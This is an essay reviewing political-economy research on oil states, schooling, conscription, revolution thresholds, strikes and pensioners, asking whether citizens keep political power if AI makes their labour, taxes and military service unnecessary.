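The largest body of evidence on governments that can do without their citizens' taxes comes from oil states. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and tested whether its oil exports, as a share of the economy, predicted its score five years later. He adjusted for income, the earlier score, the Muslim share of the population and membership in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. He estimated that depending on oil as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points.

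Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. Farming employs far more people for each dollar it earns, and most of the money goes to private growers instead of the government. The comparison therefore can't show whether citizens lose power because the state doesn't need their work or because it doesn't need their taxes.

Ross also tested the tax explanation. Governments that relied more on personal and business taxes tended to become more democratic, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. Taxes may therefore explain part of the effect, but probably not most of it. The link between these taxes and democracy also faded when he looked two or three years ahead instead of one. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who doubted that the link existed in the Middle East. Harsh taxes there had caused revolts,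 especially in the countryside, but the rebels had not demanded democracy.

Ross's article anticipated the later dispute in a footnote, which reported that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he compared each country only with its own past. This is a serious problem because Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, and those differences could explain what looks like oil's influence when the two are compared.

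Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, collected data going back to 1800 so they could follow countries over time. They looked closely at 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. In eight of them, democracy tended to decline as resource income rose. In 19 it tended to improve, and in the other 26 there was no clear pattern. They found no resource curse in their statistical tests, which also compared countries with their own past.

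Andersen and Ross (2014) replied to Haber and Menaldo in *The Big Oil Change*, using the same data. They pointed out that oil states had become somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but that other countries had democratized further and faster. Haber and Menaldo could not see this difference in their 53 countries, because all of them had oil or minerals.

Andersen and Ross also objected that most of the years since 1800 provide no evidence about oil's effects. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person, in 2007 dollars, before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies also kept most of the profits until governments nationalized the oil industry in the 1970s. By one estimate, nationalization raised governments' share of the profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

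Andersen and Ross allowed the estimated effect of oil to change around 1980 and found that oil had held back democracy since then, even when they compared countries with their own past. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so more than twice as often as oil producers.

The size of the effect is less certain. A large rise in oil income lowered a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the rise came in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. Andersen and Ross estimated that oil explained only about 3% of the variation in democracy scores among major producers after 1984.

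By their explanation, oil harmed democracy once governments, rather than companies, received the money. If AI companies kept most of their profits and paid little tax, their home country would look more like an oil producer of the 1950s than like Saudi Arabia today. Its government would still be short of money, and citizens would have more to fear from the companies' influence than from a state that didn't need their taxes.

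By 2015 most researchers had sided with Ross. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) cited an analysis that combined 29 studies and found that oil had a clear negative effect on democracy. Between 1960 and 2008, no country with more oil and gas income than Mexico successfully became a democracy.

Smith and Waldner still disagree. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, they argue that the curse is mostly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may have helped new democracies elsewhere survive. Indonesia and Mexico both became democracies despite their oil.

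Research provides fairly good evidence that oil money helps existing autocrats stay in power. The evidence that it does so because citizens pay no tax is much weaker, since autocrats can also spend the money on police and on favors for supporters.

### Norway, Guyana and Kuwait

The evidence about oil is less alarming for democracies, where many of the people who worry about AI live. Ross found in 2015 that some studies showed oil making democracies more stable, while others found no such benefit or found that it depended on wealth and institutions. His 2001 model also predicted that oil would do less harm in richer countries. In that model, a country of 20 million people that began exporting $10 billion of oil a year would lose 0.93 points on the 10-point scale if its average income was $800, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000.

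Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when companies found large oil fields off its coast in 1969. It still taxes its people heavily and saves much of its oil money in a public fund. Similarly, Masi et al. (2024) found across countries that income from resources such as oil weakened governments' ability to raise taxes, but not where institutions limited the power of the executive.

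Swenson and Schmoll argue in *Ballots over Barrels* that Guyana's huge oil discoveries have not transformed its politics as the resource curse would predict. However, Guyana has produced oil only since 2019, and Venezuela's democracy lasted for decades on oil money before it failed.

Norway's government has income from oil and has not neglected its people, which is a good reason to doubt that a government with its own income must do so. But Norway still needed its citizens' work after it found oil, and AI might make people's work unnecessary.

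Kuwait is closer to being a state that does not need its citizens' labor. Foreigners do most of the work in its private sector, most employed citizens work for the government, and citizens pay no income tax. Kuwaitis nevertheless had an elected parliament for most of the time after 1963, and its members regularly questioned ministers and blocked laws. The emir suspended the parliament in 2024 and met little open resistance. Kuwaitis therefore kept real influence for decades although the state hardly needed them, but they could do little when the ruler took it away. Kuwait was never a full democracy, so it is an imperfect guide to what would happen in one.

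### Why governments built schools

Kulveit and colleagues link public schooling to the need for educated workers, but *Education or Indoctrination?* (Paglayan 2022) links it to fear of rebellion. Paglayan collected primary school enrollment figures from 1828 to 2015 for 40 countries in Europe and Latin America, and compared countries that had a civil war with countries that had not yet had one.

In the 12 countries that had a civil war under a nondemocratic government, about 20% of children were in primary school before the war. Within 20 years of the war's start, enrollment was 11.2 percentage points higher than Paglayan would have expected without it. She is cautious about attributing the whole increase to the wars, since other things were changing in these countries too.

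Her study of Chile shows more clearly what governments wanted. After a civil war in 1859, the central government built up primary schooling mainly in the provinces that had rebelled. Politicians argued that schools would improve the morals of the poor and so prevent another war. In Prussia, Frederick II wanted village children to learn enough religion and morality to keep them from stealing and murdering, but not to learn so much that they would leave for the cities to become clerks.

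The need for workers explains early schooling less well. England led the Industrial Revolution but trailed much of Europe in primary education. In her later book, Paglayan found that internal conflict predicted the growth of schooling more consistently than industrialization, democracy or foreign wars did, according to Review of Democracy's *Is Education Always a Form of Dominance?* (2025).

In the United States, by contrast, almost all white men could vote by the 1830s, before mass schooling began, and the country never created a national curriculum, as Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools* points out. Paglayan also accepts that some governments expanded schools to support industry, especially in the 20th century, and cites East Asia in the 1950s. Kulveit and colleagues' examples of South Korea and Taiwan therefore support their argument better than the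 research they cite for it does.

Paglayan's findings may still support a broader version of the claim. In her account, rulers paid for schools because they feared the people and could not rely on force alone. They could learn from a civil war, for example, that their police might join the rebels. Replacing police with machines that could not join a revolt would remove some of that fear, and a government that no longer feared its people would have less reason to school them, even to teach obedience.

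### Military service and the vote

*War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008) explains why rulers might give up some of their power without a revolution. A government can force men into the army, but it is much harder to make them fight well. Mass armies work only if conscripts make an effort, and they make more effort if they have a stake in the country's wealth.

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested whether conscription led governments to give more men the vote. They examined 1,371 cases, each covering one country in one year, in which some men still could not vote. Governments extended the vote to poorer men in 47 of them. The estimated chance of this happening in a given year was:

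| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| No conscription | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |
| Conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

Ingesson and colleagues found that conscription was linked only to votes for men, and only around the time of the fighting. This suggests that rulers extended the vote in return for men risking their lives, rather than because they feared armed men coming home angry. The researchers reasoned that frightened rulers would make wider democratic reforms soon after a war, when soldiers were free to turn on them, but they found no such pattern.

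The bargain was not always fair. A British law of 1918 gave the vote to nearly all men and to many women over 30, partly because of women's work during the war. But many of the women who had made shells in munitions factories were under 30 and had to wait another ten years.

Ingesson and colleagues also found that democracies with conscript armies were no less likely to have coups. Conscripts helped overthrow Chile's elected government in 1973, although French conscripts defeated a revolt against President Charles de Gaulle by refusing to obey orders. Human soldiers are therefore a less reliable protection than the arguments about automated armies suggest, but replacing them would still remove a safeguard that has sometimes worked.

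Rich countries already need mass armies much less than they once did. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) argues that railroads made armies of millions possible in the 19th century, and that precise long-range weapons made such armies less useful in the late 20th. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and the men who no longer had to serve kept the right to vote.

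Other concessions have not lasted as well. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage have argued elsewhere that governments taxed the rich heavily during the world wars to compensate the people who did the fighting. The top rate of American income tax was 94% in 1944 and is 37% today. Many things besides the end of the mass army contributed to that fall. Still, the fall suggests that citizens who lose their leverage might keep their votes for a long time while gradually losing economic concessions such as high taxes on the rich.

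### When revolution is a threat

Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson put the threat of revolt at the center of their theory in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). Their condition for a revolution compares what ordinary people have now with what they would have afterward.

Suppose a country's total income is 1. The elite receives a share *e*, so everyone else has 1 − *e*. A revolution would destroy a share *d* of all income, and the rebels would divide up the rest, which is 1 − *d*. They gain from a revolution if

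1 − *d* > 1 − *e*, which means *e* > *d*.

Revolution is therefore a threat when the elite's share of income exceeds the share a revolution would destroy. The elite can prevent it by handing over at least *e* − *d*, since ordinary people would then have at least as much as they could get by fighting. The table uses invented numbers to show how automation could change the result.

| | Elite's share (*e*) | Share destroyed (*d*) | What others have now | What they would have after a revolution | Smallest concession that prevents it |
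|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| AI raises inequality | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| AI also automates force | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |

In the first case, ordinary people would gain 0.2 from a revolution. If AI only made the country more unequal, they would gain 0.5, so the elite would have to give up much more to stay safe. But if automated forces could make a revolution so destructive that only 0.05 was left, ordinary people would lose by rebelling even though they started with just 0.1, and the elite would not need to give them anything.

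The theory also explains why protesters such as the Belgian strikers of 1893 wanted the vote and not just money. A government can take back money more easily than the vote once the threat has passed.

The condition leaves out the chance of failure. Suppose rebels succeed with probability *p* and end up with nothing if they fail. They then gain on average only if *p*(1 − *d*) is larger than 1 − *e*. With today's numbers, they would need at least a two-in-three chance of success. If AI raised inequality but did not change the armed forces, a one-in-six chance would be enough, because they would have so little to lose. An elite that depended on automated force would need it to be very reliable.

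AI could also make a revolution less destructive. Engineers may flee a revolution, leaving factories idle, but a data center could keep running for whoever captured it. If rebels could take the machines intact, *d* might fall to 0.1, and the elite would have to concede far more than it does today. This would depend largely on whether the owners could shut the machines down remotely.

The most important omission is that people do not rebel as a single body, because each person would rather stay home while others take the risk. The condition can show when a revolution would be worthwhile, but not whether anyone could organize one.

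### Strikes and organization

Sociologists who study labor distinguish two kinds of worker power. Erik Olin Wright used "structural power" for the power that comes simply from workers' place in the economy, and "associational power" for the power that comes from unions, parties and other groups they form.

Beverly Silver, in *Forces of Labor* (2003), further divided structural power into two kinds. Some workers are hard to replace because their skills are scarce or few people are looking for work. Others can stop a whole system because of where they work in it. A railroad signal operator may have ordinary skills, but trains over a wide area stop if she walks out.

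The sit-down strike at General Motors in Flint, Michigan, shows how the two kinds of power work together. On December 30, 1936, workers occupied two plants that made car bodies, one with equipment that several of the company's car lines depended on. They later seized the plant that made engines for Chevrolet. The company made about 50,000 cars in December but only 125 in the first week of February. On February 11 it agreed to recognize the union.

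A minority of workers could do this because they were in the right buildings. But they also needed an organization, and theirs staged a fight at one Chevrolet plant to draw the guards away from another. Supporters outside brought food. The strikers were also lucky to have Frank Murphy as governor, who had just won office with labor's support. He sent the National Guard to keep order but refused to use it to clear the plants.

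If machines had made Michigan's cars in 1936, autoworkers would have had no structural power, but they could still have organized and voted for Frank Murphy for governor.

Silver found that organization can partly make up for a weak position in the economy. Employers could replace textile workers more easily than car workers, so textile workers relied more on strong unions and political allies. That is some reason for hope, but textile workers could still strike. People without jobs would have to rely on votes, public sympathy and their ability to disrupt daily life.

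Automation could also increase some workers' structural power for a while. If a country's whole economy ran on a few dozen data centers, the technicians who maintained them could stop far more than the strikers in Flint did. They might use that power for everyone's benefit or just to protect their own pay, and they would lose it once robots could do the maintenance.

### Pensioners

Retired people are the most obvious counterexample to the idea that political power depends on work. Politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut pensions, even though retirees no longer work, will never serve in the army, and in many cases receive more from the government than they pay in taxes.

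In May 1981, the Reagan administration proposed large cuts to the pensions of Americans who retired early. Within days, the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a resolution opposing the cuts. The political scientist Andrea Campbell argued in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that public pensions had made older people powerful by giving them enough money and free time to take part in politics, and a shared interest to defend. Older Americans went from being among the least politically active to being the most active. In the 2020 election, 76% of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24, according to the Census Bureau.

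On this evidence, income that people receive without working could strengthen democracy. If AI put most adults out of work and the government paid them all a pension, they would have time to organize and a strong reason to vote. Unlike today's pensioners, they would also be a majority.

The reply is that pensioners live among people who work. Their children would have to support them if pensions fell, and most workers expect to retire, so a threat to pensions angers people who can strike. Pensioners can also point to the contributions they made while working. Most importantly, workers may be the reason that governments continue to hold fair elections, in which case pensioners' power as voters depends on workers' leverage.

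Some of these supports would survive the end of work better than others. People would still care about their parents in an automated economy, but nobody would have wages to strike over, and younger people would have made no contributions. The most important part of the reply, the argument that workers protect elections, has the least direct evidence. Workers in rich democracies rarely strike to defend elections, perhaps because governments know that they could.

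Pensioners have also won concessions where elections were weak. In January 2005, the Russian government replaced benefits such as free bus travel with cash payments that many pensioners thought were too small. After pensioners blocked roads in several cities, the government brought forward a pension increase, and many regions restored free or cheap travel. Russia had plenty of oil money, and the protesters had no work to withhold. But the police were human, and ordering them to drag old people off the road would have been risky for any government. A government with automated police might have been less worried about giving that order.

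### Evidence that could settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from democracies where the share of tax revenue that comes from workers falls while elections and the armed forces stay much as they are. If citizens' power depends on their taxes and work, governments would gradually pay less attention to what ordinary voters want, starting with expensive policies such as schools and unemployment benefits. If elections are enough to preserve that power, policy would follow public opinion as closely as before. Political scientists already compare opinion polls with the laws that governments pass, so they could begin collecting this evidence now.

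Local governments may provide an earlier test. Loudoun County, Virginia, has one of the world's largest clusters of data centers and gets a large part of its tax revenue from them. Researchers could study whether officials in such counties listen less to residents and more to data center companies as the companies' share of tax revenue grows. The test would be incomplete, because residents still have jobs and can move away, and state law limits what a county can do to them.

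To get separate evidence about force, researchers could compare protests of similar size before and after police adopt automated surveillance or armed drones. If governments concede less afterward, and not just because harsher governments buy more of this technology, citizens have probably lost coercive leverage. If governments concede as much as before, votes and public opinion probably matter more than Acemoglu and Robinson's condition implies.

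The hardest case to study is a country that stops needing its citizens' work, taxes and military service all at once. No such country exists. Kuwait comes close on work and taxes, but it still relies on human soldiers and police. Researchers may therefore have to look at whether payments to people without jobs are cut before or after elections and courts weaken. If governments cut the payments while elections are still fair, voting alone was not protecting those people. If the cuts come only after leaders have weakened elections and courts, those institutions were protecting people more than the theories about labor allow.
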